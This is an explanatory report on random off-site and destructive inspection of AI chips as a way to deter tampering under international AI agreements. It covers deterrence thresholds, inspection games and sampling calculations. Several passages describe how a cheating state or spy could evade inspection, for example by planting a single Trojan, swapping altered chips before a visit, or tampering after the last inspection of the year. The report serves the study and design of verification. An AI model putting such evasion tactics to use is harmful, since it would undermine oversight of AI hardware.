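# Off-site and destructive inspection of AI hardware as a deterrent to tampering

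## What off-site and destructive inspection are, and whom they are meant to deter

Off-site inspection of AI hardware means removing a device from the building where its owner runs it and examining it in a laboratory the inspector trusts. Destructive inspection means examining a device in a way that leaves it unusable, such as stripping down a chip to photograph its circuits. Researchers have proposed both, usually for a small random sample of devices, to check compliance with international AI agreements and to keep spying equipment out of AI data centres.

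Large AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that people can count, lock up and watch. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes hardware easier to control verifiably than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. But if somebody has secretly changed the chips, or the devices that watch them, readings from that hardware may be meaningless.

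Suppose two rival states agree not to train any AI model above a certain size. One has a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each with a serial number and a security feature that logs what the chip computes. Inspectors from the other state arrive at short notice with a random list of 100 serial numbers. Staff remove those chips, both sides watch them being sealed in containers, and the inspectors fly them home. In the laboratory, technicians run electrical tests and then delayer each chip, which means removing its layers one at a time and imaging each with an electron microscope before going on to the next. They compare the images with the reference design, the trusted description of what the chip should contain.

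Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed. At that price, inspectors who destroy 100 of the building's 100,000 chips lose $3 million of equipment, a thousandth of what all the chips cost. They learn something about the chips they destroyed, but they still need to know about the 99,900 that remain.

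### Parties and terms

The Prover is the party that claims to be following the rules, and inspectors examine its hardware. The Verifier checks that claim, directly or through an agency acting for it. Harack and colleagues point out that some agreements make each state both Prover and Verifier, as the one in the example would.

Tampering means secretly changing a device's design, manufacture or assembly so that the device does something other than what its owner or maker claims. A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change inside a chip. For example, a few extra transistors could disable logging whenever a certain pattern of data arrives. Whoever tampers is called the Attacker. This term is separate from Prover and Verifier because either of them, a supplier or an outside state can have a motive to tamper.

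The simplest inspections happen on site. In the *Summary* of its verification research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, describes inspectors who visit data centres to count chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras. It says such visits could start almost immediately with current technology. Under the treaty text proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), owners must switch off AI hardware when no method gives enough assurance about what it is doing, and inspectors on site may continually confirm that it stays off.

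An inspector in a server hall can notice a missing chip, a broken seal or an extra circuit board, but not an altered transistor. A laboratory has heavier instruments and more time. It could in principle X-ray a chip, test it and send it back, so off-site inspection need not be destructive. But the Prover would then have to reinstall a chip that had spent weeks in a rival's laboratory, and would have good reason to distrust it. Destructive inspection avoids this problem because the chip is never returned.

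Inspectors also have a physical reason to destroy the specimen. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows a non-destructive way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip, which are spread over dozens of layers. Nor does anyone know how to prove that two chips are identical, so a state that dissects dozens of chips can only draw inferences about the ones still running.

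The strength of that inference depends a good deal on how the chips were altered. If the attacker changed the templates on the production line, every chip carries the Trojan, and inspecting just one could expose it. If the attacker altered only 20 of the 100,000 chips, a random sample of 100 will miss all of them about 98% of the time. Specialists also disagree about whether a laboratory can read the most advanced chips at all, even destructively.

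### Who might tamper, and why

The obvious attacker is the Prover, which may want to run forbidden work on chips that still report permitted work. Training a leading model takes many chips. In a rough cost estimate, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) assumes that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. A Prover that wants to hide that much work by altering the chips themselves has to tamper with a similar number of them, and random sampling is well suited to catching tampering on that scale.

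The number of devices that the Prover must compromise depends on which rule it wants to break. Aarne and Petrie (2025) sort attacks by this number in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which is about the flexHEG, a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a protected enclosure and certify what the chip does. Breaking rules on how developers train AI would require compromising a large number of devices. Compromising a few would allow some violations of rules on deploying a finished model or adjusting it with further training. Extracting a powerful model from the protected system might require compromising only one.

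The side that does the checking can also tamper. Many verification schemes would have the Prover host network taps, which copy data passing between chips, or sensors that record power use. Baker and colleagues warn that without strong precautions this monitoring equipment could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They propose that the Prover scan the devices it is about to host, tear down a random sample of them, and physically limit what the rest can transmit.

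A Verifier that wants to spy may need only one altered device in the right place. Harack and colleagues describe a single piece of modified hardware that lets a third party into a protected group of AI chips, where it can access large amounts of unencrypted data. Sabotaging a whole data centre would presumably take many altered devices and some way of triggering them together. Baker and colleagues give this as one reason for keeping the monitors off the internet, since the Verifier could then not easily send a message to many of them at once.

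A supplier can also put the weakness into the design itself, which is subtler. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A chip with such a flaw matches its reference design, so a laboratory that only compares the two will pass it. Baker and colleagues treat an untrusted designer as a further problem. Inspectors then have to establish that the design contains no backdoor (a hidden way in), as well as that the chip follows the design.

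The remaining attacker is a state outside the agreement that tampers with hardware in transit. It might want the data or trained models that will later pass through the equipment, and compromising one or a few devices could be enough to get them. It might also want the agreement to collapse, in which case it would benefit if inspectors found a Trojan in the Prover's data centre. The proposals deal with this attacker mostly through secure transport. Aarne and Petrie call for tamper-evident packaging between facilities, and Baker calls for video surveillance in transit, with GPS devices and security for the vehicles. A laboratory can still find tampering that these measures failed to stop, but because the state is outside the agreement and hosts none of the hardware, it has little to fear from a finding unless someone can trace the tampering back to it.

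When inspectors sample devices at random, the number of altered devices matters more than who altered them. Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection might seriously constrain a cheat who has to modify a broad array of hardware. Where one modified piece is enough, they consider it infeasible to guard against tampering by inspecting finished chips. Even if inspection can't protect against that attacker, it might still deter them, because a small risk of discovery can weigh heavily if the penalty is large.

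### Who has proposed it

Several schemes include random inspection of this sort, though they differ in what they sample and when. Most assume a formidable opponent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the full report behind MIRI's summary, assumes that well-resourced states will try to subvert the checks.

| Proposal | What inspectors sample | What they do with the sample |
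|---|---|---|
| Baker | AI chips in data centres and storage, including soon after production | Choose chips by their unique identifiers, get access from the operator, check for tampering |
| Scher and Thiergart | A few newly made chips | Confirm that the chips implement the intended design |
| Aarne and Petrie | About 1 in 1,000 finished flexHEG devices | Test behaviour, provoke the self-disabling mechanism, image the chip in detail (the costlier steps on a subset only) |
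| Baker and colleagues | Monitoring devices, and the hardware on which verification relies | Tear down devices; delayer and scan chips, and check their circuits against the claimed design |

Harack and colleagues discuss dissection mainly to point out its limits. They conclude that a verification scheme should either have the parties jointly oversee the making of advanced chips or keep such chips out of the part of the system that everyone has to trust. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, but they too call delayering, scanning and circuit verification technically ambitious.

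Every scheme in the table combines laboratory inspection with other measures. Baker adds video surveillance and human sources, and says explicitly that the scheme demonstrates what could be done and is not a policy suggestion. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, overseers watch the factory and assign chips at random to testing sites before the chips are imaged.

Which attackers are deterred depends on when devices are sampled. Imaging devices as they leave the factory can deter a dishonest manufacturer, but not a Prover who tampers with them after delivery. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, that Prover instead faces random on-site visits, where inspectors look for signs of tampering and check that the registered owner still controls the device. To deter this Prover through laboratory inspection, inspectors would have to take samples from data centres in service, as in the example of the 100 chips.

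### A national laboratory or an international body

The inspector could be an international organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, or the intelligence service or weapons laboratory of one of the parties. Aarne and Petrie leave open whether production should be overseen by an international body with staff or monitors from member states, by each key member state independently, or by both.

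National intelligence agencies can probably detect more than an international inspectorate can. Baker looked at the four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations were prompted mainly or entirely by tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the IAEA had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. Baker attributes the agencies' role to their far greater experience of spying, intercepting signals and monitoring supply chains. These cases involved finding hidden buildings, so they apply to dissecting chips only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable, since a state that plants Trojans in other people's hardware has also learned where to look for them.

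A national laboratory can also keep its methods secret, which is the only way to keep an attacker unsure what its microscopes can detect. The members of an international body would normally want to know how it reaches its findings, and the attacker may be one of them.

Secrecy makes it harder to use evidence that the laboratory finds. Harack and colleagues describe a disclosure dilemma, in which a state may withhold evidence of a violation because publishing it would reveal how the state got it. Other governments may also discount an accusation based on a rival's unpublished methods, but might accept the same finding from a body that includes their own staff.

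The Prover has its own objection to a national laboratory. Delayering exposes a chip's structure to whoever operates the microscope, and leading chip designs contain trade secrets that companies and their governments guard closely. An international body would see the same structure but have less obvious use for it. Aarne and Petrie are similarly ambivalent about intelligence services. They want background checks on production staff for links to national intelligence agencies, but they also want those agencies to look for violations and to attack the production process in authorised tests.

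### Deterrence, detection and prevention

Prevention makes tampering impossible or too difficult. For example, an enclosure might disable the chip when someone opens it, or a manufacturing machine might produce only the approved design. Dismantling a sample of chips does not prevent tampering in this sense, because it leaves the chips in the data centre unchanged. Detection means discovering tampering after it has happened. Deterrence means that an attacker who could tamper chooses not to, for fear of the consequences.

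Inspection can detect tampering without deterring it, as when inspectors find a Trojan whose author thought the risk worth taking. If a laboratory finds nothing for years, that could mean that the threat of inspection deterred tampering, that nobody wanted to tamper, or that the laboratory missed Trojans in the hardware it examined, and its record alone can't show which.

Aarne and Petrie concentrate on detection and assume that retaliation can deter any attack that inspectors can detect. The relevant opponent is a covert adversary, an attacker who cheats only if the risk of getting caught is low enough. For the assumption to hold, inspectors must sample a large enough share of the devices (the sampling rate, *s*), and the laboratory must recognise tampering when it examines a tampered device (the laboratory detection rate, *d*). Together with the number of altered devices, these two rates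 determine the catch probability, *q*, which is the chance that inspectors pick and recognise at least one altered device. Somebody must then blame the attacker and impose a penalty, which happens with the attribution probability, *a*. The attacker must also believe all of this before it acts. Tampering stops being worthwhile once *q* rises above a deterrence threshold, *q\**, which depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose.

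## How the risk of being caught enters an attacker's decision

The deterrence threshold comes from a short calculation. Suppose that an attacker gains *G* if its tampering goes unnoticed and loses *L* if inspectors find it, and that complying is worth zero. Inspectors catch the tampering with probability *q*, so the attacker can expect (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*. That is positive only while *q* stays below

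*q\** = *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose an attacker gains *G* = 1 if the tampering goes undiscovered and loses *L* = 4 if it is discovered. The attacker expects to lose if the chance of discovery is above a threshold of *G*/(*G* + *L*), which here is 20%. At a 10% chance, it expects 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and goes ahead. At 30%, it expects 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 and is deterred. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. For a 1% chance of discovery to deter an attacker, the loss would have to be more than 99 times the gain.

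The economist Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* made it standard to treat an offender as someone who compares the expected return from a crime with the return from doing something else. This implies that an enforcer can use heavier penalties instead of more frequent checks, which is attractive when every check destroys a $30,000 chip.

Tampering also has a cost *c*, whether or not it succeeds, which lowers the threshold to (*G* − *c*) / (*G* + *L*). In the example, a cost of 0.5 halves the threshold to 0.1, and at a cost of 1 the attacker would not tamper even if there were no inspections. Inspection can raise *c*, because an attacker who expects electron microscopes to be used has to design a Trojan that would escape detection. But that design work also makes the Trojan harder to recognise, which lowers *q*.

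### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers have a similar problem when parties who distrust each other want to compute something jointly without revealing their secret inputs. Traditionally, they designed protocols to protect against either an opponent who follows the instructions but studies everything it receives, or one who may do anything. Protocols of the first kind gave weak protection, and those of the second kind were usually too slow to use. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) proposed an opponent in between, called the covert adversary.

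Their protocols have a deterrence factor, *ε*, above 0 and at most 1, which is roughly the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. More exactly, if a strategy would succeed in cheating with probability *p*, the honest parties catch it with probability at least *εp*. The definition includes *p* because a party that cheats only one time in 100 can't be caught half the time. A party can still cheat successfully, and may then learn everyone's secrets. But when the protocol detects cheating, it identifies the culprit, and it must never implicate a party that didn't cheat.

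The method for reaching a given *ε* resembles destructive inspection. One party prepares several encrypted copies of the computation, the other has all but one opened and checked, and the two then use the remaining copy. With three copies and a second security setting of three, *ε* is 1/2, and with both at ten it is about 9/10. The checker can open nine copies out of ten because they take little computing to make, whereas a chip inspector might be able to afford to destroy only one chip in 1,000.

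The definition does not specify how much a cheater who is caught would lose. Aumann and Lindell believe that in many business, political and diplomatic settings, the parties cannot tolerate the embarrassment and bad press. They made *ε* adjustable because some parties will weigh that risk against the benefits, but they give no formula for setting it. The threshold *q\** can be used to set it, because a protocol guarantees that *q* is at least *ε* and so deters any attacker whose *q\** is below *ε*. A protocol with *ε* = 1/2 would easily deter the attacker with *G* = 1 and *L* = 4, but not one with *G* = 4 and *L* = 1, whose threshold is 0.8.

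They also distinguish between a cheat who learns nothing when caught and one who gets the secrets either way, and compare the second to a bank robber who gets to keep the money even when caught. The distinction matters for hardware because the Prover may already have trained the forbidden model by the time technicians finish delayering a chip. An attacker who keeps *G* regardless expects *G* − *qL*, so its threshold is *G*/*L*. In the running example, the threshold rises only from 0.2 to 0.25. But if *L* equals *G*, it rises from 0.5 to 1, so only certain detection deters.

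A covert adversary is a natural assumption in AI verification, because a state that joins an agreement and cheats usually wants to keep benefiting from the other side's restraint, so it has to stay hidden. An openly hostile attacker can keep trying until it succeeds once, but a covert one has to get past every check every time. Designers can therefore combine imperfect methods. Two independent methods that each catch 12% of attempts together catch about 23%, enough to pass a 20% threshold that neither reaches alone.

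There are reasons to be cautious about applying the model to hardware. A state can rehearse an attack on copies of the equipment in its own laboratories and wait to use it until it works reliably. The value of *q* for hardware rests on estimates of how well inspectors sample devices and recognise Trojans, whereas *ε* rests on a mathematical proof under certain cryptographic assumptions. An inspection laboratory also cannot promise never to accuse an innocent party, since an odd-looking circuit may be a manufacturing fault.

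### Inspection games

So far *q* has been a fixed number. In practice the inspector chooses how often to inspect, and may do so less often if it expects everyone to comply. Inspection games model the inspector's and attacker's decisions together. The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied an early version, in which an inspector must spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods. Michael Maschler extended it in 1966 to cases where the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed.

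In the simplest version, each side makes one decision. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the inspector's payoff and the second is the attacker's. The numbers are invented. An inspection here always finds any tampering, so the probability of inspection equals *q*.

| | Attacker complies | Attacker tampers |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −1, 0 | −3, −4 |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −12, 1 |

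The inspector loses 1 by inspecting and 12 by missing a Trojan. If an inspection finds a Trojan, the inspector loses another 2, because the agreement has failed to deter the attacker. This follows Maschler's assumption that both sides prefer compliance to a violation that inspectors catch.

No pair of fixed choices by the attacker and the inspector is stable. If the attacker complies, the inspector would rather save money by not inspecting. If the inspector doesn't inspect, the attacker would rather tamper. The inspector would then rather inspect, which makes the attacker comply again. Merlone, Orlando and Dal Forno (2024) note in *Dynamical inspection game with continuous strategies* that in the standard game between a manager and a worker, the only equilibrium has both sides acting at random, although their combined payoff would be highest if the worker worked honestly and the manager never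 checked.

At that equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its behaviour. The attacker is indifferent between tampering and not tampering when (1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 0, so the inspector inspects 20% of the time, the same as *q\**. If the attacker tampers with probability *x*, the inspector's expected payoff is −1 − 2*x* from inspecting and −12*x* from not inspecting. These are equal at *x* = 0.1, so the attacker tampers 10% of the time and usually gets away with it. The inspector's average payoff is −1.2.

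Raising the penalty doesn't change how often this attacker tampers. If the penalty *L* rises from 4 to 9, the inspector cuts the inspection rate from 20% to 10%, but the tampering rate *x* stays at 0.1 because it depends only on the inspector's payoffs. Tampering does fall if inspection becomes cheaper. If an inspection costs 0.5 instead of 1, *x* drops to 0.05.

The result changes if the inspector can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose it announces that it will inspect 21% of the time and the attacker believes it. Tampering is then worth 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05 to the attacker, so it complies. The inspector's average loss drops from 1.2 to 0.21, even though it inspects only slightly more often. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, describes it as a natural fit for inspection.

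The promise to keep inspecting is hard to keep once the attacker complies, because every inspection then looks like a waste. A finance ministry may ask why inspectors keep destroying good chips and finding nothing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who decides whether to inspect by using a roulette wheel or some other device whose odds the other side can verify. A treaty could similarly fix the sampling rate and have both parties watch the draw. Off-site sampling makes the rate easier to verify, because the Prover sees exactly how many chips the inspectors take away. But the Prover can't see how good the laboratory is, so committing to a sampling rate only partly commits the inspectors to a given *q*.

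A commitment also has to cover the whole period in which the attacker would gain from tampering. In Dresher's game, the attacker can count the inspector's visits. If the inspector has one inspection to use during the year, with the same *G* = 1 and *L* = 4, the solution in von Stengel gives each of the first 11 months a 1/16 chance of the inspection and the last month a 5/16 chance. Even if the inspector commits to this schedule, the attacker can comply until the inspection is over and then tamper safely. This works unless the inspection falls in the last month, so the attacker expects to gain 11/16 of the full prize.

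That game assumes that inspectors can detect a violation only in the period when it happens. A Trojan etched into a chip is still there the next year, so the problem is more serious when the Prover can swap altered devices in and out. Inspectors could avoid the problem by keeping the Prover from knowing which sample is the year's last.

False alarms weaken the incentive to comply. If an honest Prover faces a 5% chance of the full penalty, complying is worth −0.2 instead of zero, and the threshold in the running example rises from 0.20 to 0.24. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspector who announces its procedures can still induce legal behaviour when false alarms are possible.

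### Games about hardware Trojans

According to *The Seeker's Dilemma* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024), Kamhoua and others built the first game-theory model specifically about Trojans. It is a zero-sum game (one side's gain is exactly the other's loss) between an attacker who inserts a Trojan and a defender who chooses which tests to run. They looked for the set of tests that works best against an intelligent attacker. Later versions added limited testing budgets and human error. In one by Das and others, the defender first studies the attacker's habits, which gives the attacker a reason to pretend to be less intelligent.

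Saad, Sanjab and colleagues (2017), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Game*, worked through a numerical example in which a chip manufacturer inserts one of four types of Trojan, which would do damage worth 1, 2, 4 or 12. The buyer can test for only two types, but a test always detects a Trojan of the type it is for. If the buyer catches the Trojan, the manufacturer pays a fine of 8. The researchers chose these values for illustration because no data on real cases existed.

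When both sides choose rationally, the manufacturer inserts the most damaging Trojan least often, about 16% of the time, because the buyer tests for it most. The buyer gains 2.19 on average. At a fine of about 3, neither side gains on average, and the simple threshold *q\** applies again. With a fine of 3, *q\** is 25% for the mildest Trojan and 80% for the worst, and the buyer has to test for each type about that often to make all four unprofitable.

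They then replaced rational calculation with part of prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. At the level of distortion they assumed for both players, the manufacturer moved towards the less damaging Trojans and the buyer concentrated on the worst two. The buyer's average gain fell by 30%, to 1.54, and the break-even fine rose to about 4.

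Misjudging risk can also deter attackers. Under the same weighting, a 1% chance of capture feels like 12%. For an attacker with *G* = 1 and *L* = 4 who is only deciding whether to tamper, the weighting lowers the threshold from 20% to just under 7%. Rare inspections could then deter more than the rational calculation suggests. However, the weighting comes from experiments on individuals, and it's unclear how well it describes a government.

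The bigger limitation for studying deterrence is that the manufacturer in this game has to insert a Trojan. With a fine of 8, it expects to lose 2.19 and would do better to make honest chips, but the game does not allow that. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) criticises zero-sum inspection models for this reason, and also because both sides want to avoid false alarms. A zero-sum game can include a fine, as this one does, but it has to count the fine as the defender's gain. The buyer is then better off catching a Trojan than receiving a clean chip, whereas a treaty inspector would prefer the clean chip. Zero-sum games whose only payoff is the damage done contain no penalty. These models are useful for deciding what to test for, but of little use for judging whether testing would deter tampering.

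### When the prize is winning an AI race

The model closest to an AI agreement is in an appendix by Aarne and Petrie. Two powers have agreed to limit AI development, and each decides whether to keep to the agreement or violate it in secret. Once one side discovers a violation, it abandons the limits too and an unrestricted race begins. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth *U(W)*, and losing it is worth zero, as is a catastrophe that ruins both. *P(doom)* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *P(W|D)* is the chance that the side that cheated first goes on to win. Neither side wants to cheat if

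*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)* < 1.

They suggest that *U(W)* might be at most 1.5 and *P(doom)*, the chance of catastrophe, at least 0.1. The agreement then holds as long as the first cheat's chance of winning is below 0.74. They think fast detection could keep it below that level, because a rival who reacts at once would leave the cheat with close to even odds. If *U(W)* is 1.5, a *P(doom)* above one third also deters cheating, however large the head start.

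This model has no separate probability of being caught, but one is easy to add. Suppose a cheater wins half the time if inspectors find the tampering early and 90% of the time if they don't. With the suggested values, including 1.5 for winning, inspectors need about a 40% chance of finding the tampering early to deter cheating. If winning is worth 2, they need about 86%. Above roughly 2.2, even certain and immediate detection doesn't deter cheating, because a 50% chance of winning is already better than cooperating.

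Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is sensitive to *U(W)*. They put it between 2 and 10 for a state that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, but they chose 1.5 because they think states care less about gains beyond what they already hold. Much of the case for deterrence therefore depends on a guess about what governments want. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. A state would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed, and they admit that allowing for this could make cheating somewhat more tempting.

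Unlike in the earlier models, the cheat here pays no fine and loses only the cooperation it had and part of its head start. This makes speed especially important for destructive inspection. A laboratory that correctly identifies the Trojan may still fail to deter the Prover if the forbidden training run has already finished. Aarne and Petrie add that a head start could be larger where the hardware itself blocks forbidden work, since a state that got around the block would be racing rivals who were still bound by it.

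All these models assume that the decision-maker weighs gains and losses for the state as a whole, but the people who decide may face only some of them. An intelligence agency might get the credit if an operation succeeds, while the foreign ministry deals with the scandal if it fails. The agency's own *L* would then be lower than the state's, and its threshold higher.

War or a close race can also raise the threshold by making compliance dangerous. The basic formula assigns compliance a payoff of zero, but a government that believes its rival is already cheating may expect to lose heavily by complying. If that loss is *B*, the threshold becomes (*G* + *B*) / (*G* + *L*). With *G* = 1 and *L* = 4, a loss of 3 raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8. At a loss of 4, being caught is no worse than complying, so no probability of being caught will deter the government. Inspections of the rival's chips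 could help by giving the government some evidence that the rival is keeping to the agreement.

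## Choosing which devices to destroy, and how many

Inspectors can raise the catch probability *q* by destroying more devices. The gain from each extra device depends on how many the attacker altered, and some attacks alter so few that sampling is unlikely to catch them.

### From the sampling rate to the catch probability

If inspectors pick a share *s* of all devices at random, any one tampered device escapes the draw with probability 1 − *s*. All *n* tampered devices escape with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The chance that inspectors pick at least one is therefore

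1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

In Aarne and Petrie's example for their flexHEG devices, inspectors who sample one device in 1,000 have a 63% chance of picking at least one of a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. The 63% is correct, but in a footnote they mislabel the formula above as the chance that the sample contains none of the tampered devices. That chance is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, or 37% here.

The laboratory also has to recognise the tampering, which it does with probability *d*. Inspectors then catch any one tampered device with probability *sd*, and the catch probability is

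*q* = 1 − (1 − *sd*)ⁿ.

The table shows the results for a sampling rate of one in 1,000. The second column is also the probability of catching tampering with a perfect laboratory.

| Tampered devices (*n*) | Inspectors pick at least one | *q* if *d* = 0.5 and errors are independent | *q* if *d* = 0.5 and the laboratory recognises all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
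| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 50% |

The last column is there because the formula for *q* assumes that each examination has an independent chance of finding a Trojan. That is reasonable if the laboratory misses Trojans because it sometimes spoils a specimen. But an attacker would probably put the same Trojan in every chip, and a laboratory that can't detect it in one chip won't detect it in the others. In the extreme case, *q* equals *d* × [1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ], which never exceeds *d* no matter how many chips the inspectors destroy.

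The sampling rate can also be lower than it looks. If the laboratory saves money by imaging only one in ten of the sampled devices, the rate for a Trojan that shows up only in images drops from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the 63% chance of detection in Aarne and Petrie's example falls to 9.5%.

### Thousands of altered chips, or one

The next table shows how many chips inspectors must destroy for a 20% or 95% chance of catching the attacker, again in a data centre with 100,000 chips and assuming a perfect laboratory. The deterrence threshold *q\** in the running example is about 20%. The costs use the H100 price of $30,000 from Baker, Kulp and colleagues and exclude the laboratory's work.

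| Altered chips | Destroyed for a 20% chance | Cost | Destroyed for a 95% chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | $600 million | 95,000 | $2.85 billion |
| 100 | 223 | $6.7 million | about 2,950 | $89 million |
| 1,000 | 23 | $0.7 million | about 300 | $9 million |
| 10,000 | 3 | $0.09 million | 29 | $0.9 million |

If 1,000 chips have been altered, destroying enough chips to be nearly certain of catching at least one costs $9 million, or 0.3% of the cost of the fleet. If only one has been altered, a 20% chance of catching it requires destroying a fifth of the data centre's chips, at a cost of $600 million. Few Verifiers would ask for that much destruction, and no Prover would agree to it.

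The number of chips that inspectors must destroy depends on the share that the attacker altered. If the same 1,000 altered chips were spread through a fleet of one million, inspectors would have to destroy about 3,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding one, at a cost of $90 million. Harack and colleagues expect data centres to run millions to tens of millions of AI chips at the same time. Attacks that need a fixed number of chips, rather than a fixed share of the fleet, therefore get easier to hide as the world builds more chips.

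The case for sampling is strongest for large training runs. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme for verifying such runs in which each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The Prover would have to report these logs and keep records showing how the weights were produced. To hide a run, the Prover would have to conceal the logs of every chip used in it. Inspectors who kept sampling chips and reading their logs would very probably reach one of those chips eventually, especially if the run used thousands of them.

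Shavit's inspectors read the logs and leave the chips intact, so they can sample many more chips than inspectors who destroy what they take. However, the logs are useful only if the chips record them accurately. Inspectors could check this by dismantling a smaller sample, which would have a good chance of catching tampering because the Prover would have to rig every chip in the run. Shavit also wants to monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can collect a large stock of untracked chips. Sampling can't replace this monitoring, because inspectors can only sample chips on their list.

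Data theft is the opposite case because, as Harack and colleagues warn, the thief may need only one altered device. The first row of the table applies to this thief, who can ignore a sample of 300 chips because it has only a 0.3% chance of including the altered one. To deter the thief, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 300 times the gain.

Inspectors can improve these odds if the altered device has to be in one of a few places. If, for example, only 50 devices in the building handle unencrypted traffic between groups of chips, inspectors who know this can draw ten of them and have a 20% chance of finding the altered one. They must understand the building well enough to know where a single device could do the damage, and the attacker will look for a place they overlooked.

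Inspectors can spread the 300-chip sample over a year. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are altered and stay in place, taking 25 chips a month gives a 22% chance of catching the attacker in the first month, 53% by the end of the third and 95% by the end of the year. The attacker also faces a new draw every month, whereas a single annual draw could come after the forbidden training run has finished.

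### Drawing the sample

These figures assume that the draw is random and that the Prover hands over the chips the inspectors picked. Either assumption can fail if one side controls the procedure.

A Prover that draws the sample can leave out the altered chips. If the Verifier draws it alone, the Prover may suspect the Verifier of picking the chips that would reveal most about secret work. They can avoid both problems by drawing jointly. Each side seals a random number, and they open the numbers only after both are sealed. The two numbers together determine which serial numbers to take, so neither side can steer the result as long as the other's number is random. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes posted on the forum of the blockchain organisation Flashbots, suggests a similar solution for commercial chips. The manufacturer would list every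 chip of a batch in a public register, and a publicly verifiable source of random numbers would then pick the ones to destroy.

The workshop also considered letting whistleblowers put down a deposit to nominate chips for analysis. Analyzing a few nominated chips could be more likely to catch an attacker who altered only one than analyzing a large random sample. If a tip narrows the search to 100 chips, destroying 20 of them gives the same 20% chance of finding the altered chip as destroying 20,000 at random. The Verifier would need the right to pick some chips without explaining why, which is what the Prover feared about letting it draw the sample alone. A quota for such picks might be a workable compromise.

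Short notice matters because the Prover could otherwise replace the altered chips before the inspectors arrive. According to Baker, the IAEA's standard agreements required states to give nuclear inspectors access at 24 hours' notice. States that signed the stricter Additional Protocol agreed to two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

Keeping the list secret until the inspectors are in the server hall is probably even more important. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 chips are altered and the inspectors plan to take 300. On average, the list contains three altered chips. A Prover that sees it the evening before has to replace just those three. Otherwise it has to replace all 1,000, which would be difficult to hide if done in two hours. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices could log power losses and that inspectors could ask the Prover to explain any gaps. They also suggest watching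 installed clusters with tamper-resistant cameras.

The Prover might also claim that a chip on the list has broken down and been scrapped. This is plausible, since Harack and colleagues note that AI chips often need maintenance or fail entirely. Aarne and Petrie would therefore require owners to discard failed devices verifiably, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. Failed chips would also be cheap specimens, but they can't replace the random sample, because a Prover could keep its altered chips working and out of the scrap.

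### Identifying, sealing and moving the chips

To choose chips at random, inspectors need a complete list of them and a way to tell one chip from another. Harack and colleagues describe a registry that records each chip's identifier and its owner. A chip could prove its identity with a private cryptographic key stored inside it, although there are serious doubts about how secure such keys are. If inspectors only update the registry during physical visits, they could instead mark each chip with adhesive glitter and photograph the pattern. The pattern is random and difficult to copy, and moving the glitter to another chip would probably disturb it.

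Factories also give chips permanent numbers. Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes the electronic chip ID, which the factory burns into tiny one-way fuses on each chip before packaging it. The number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer (the silicon disc the chip was cut from) and the chip's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. An attacker could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but couldn't replace it with a number of their choice without removing the packaging and rebuilding circuitry with an ion beam.

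Cankaya is confident that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already keeps a record of these numbers. He wants it to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which would expose any later change without revealing the numbers themselves. Inspectors could then check a data centre's list against the factory's. This would catch an invented number or two chips with the same number, but not a chip that left the factory with a Trojan and a genuine number.

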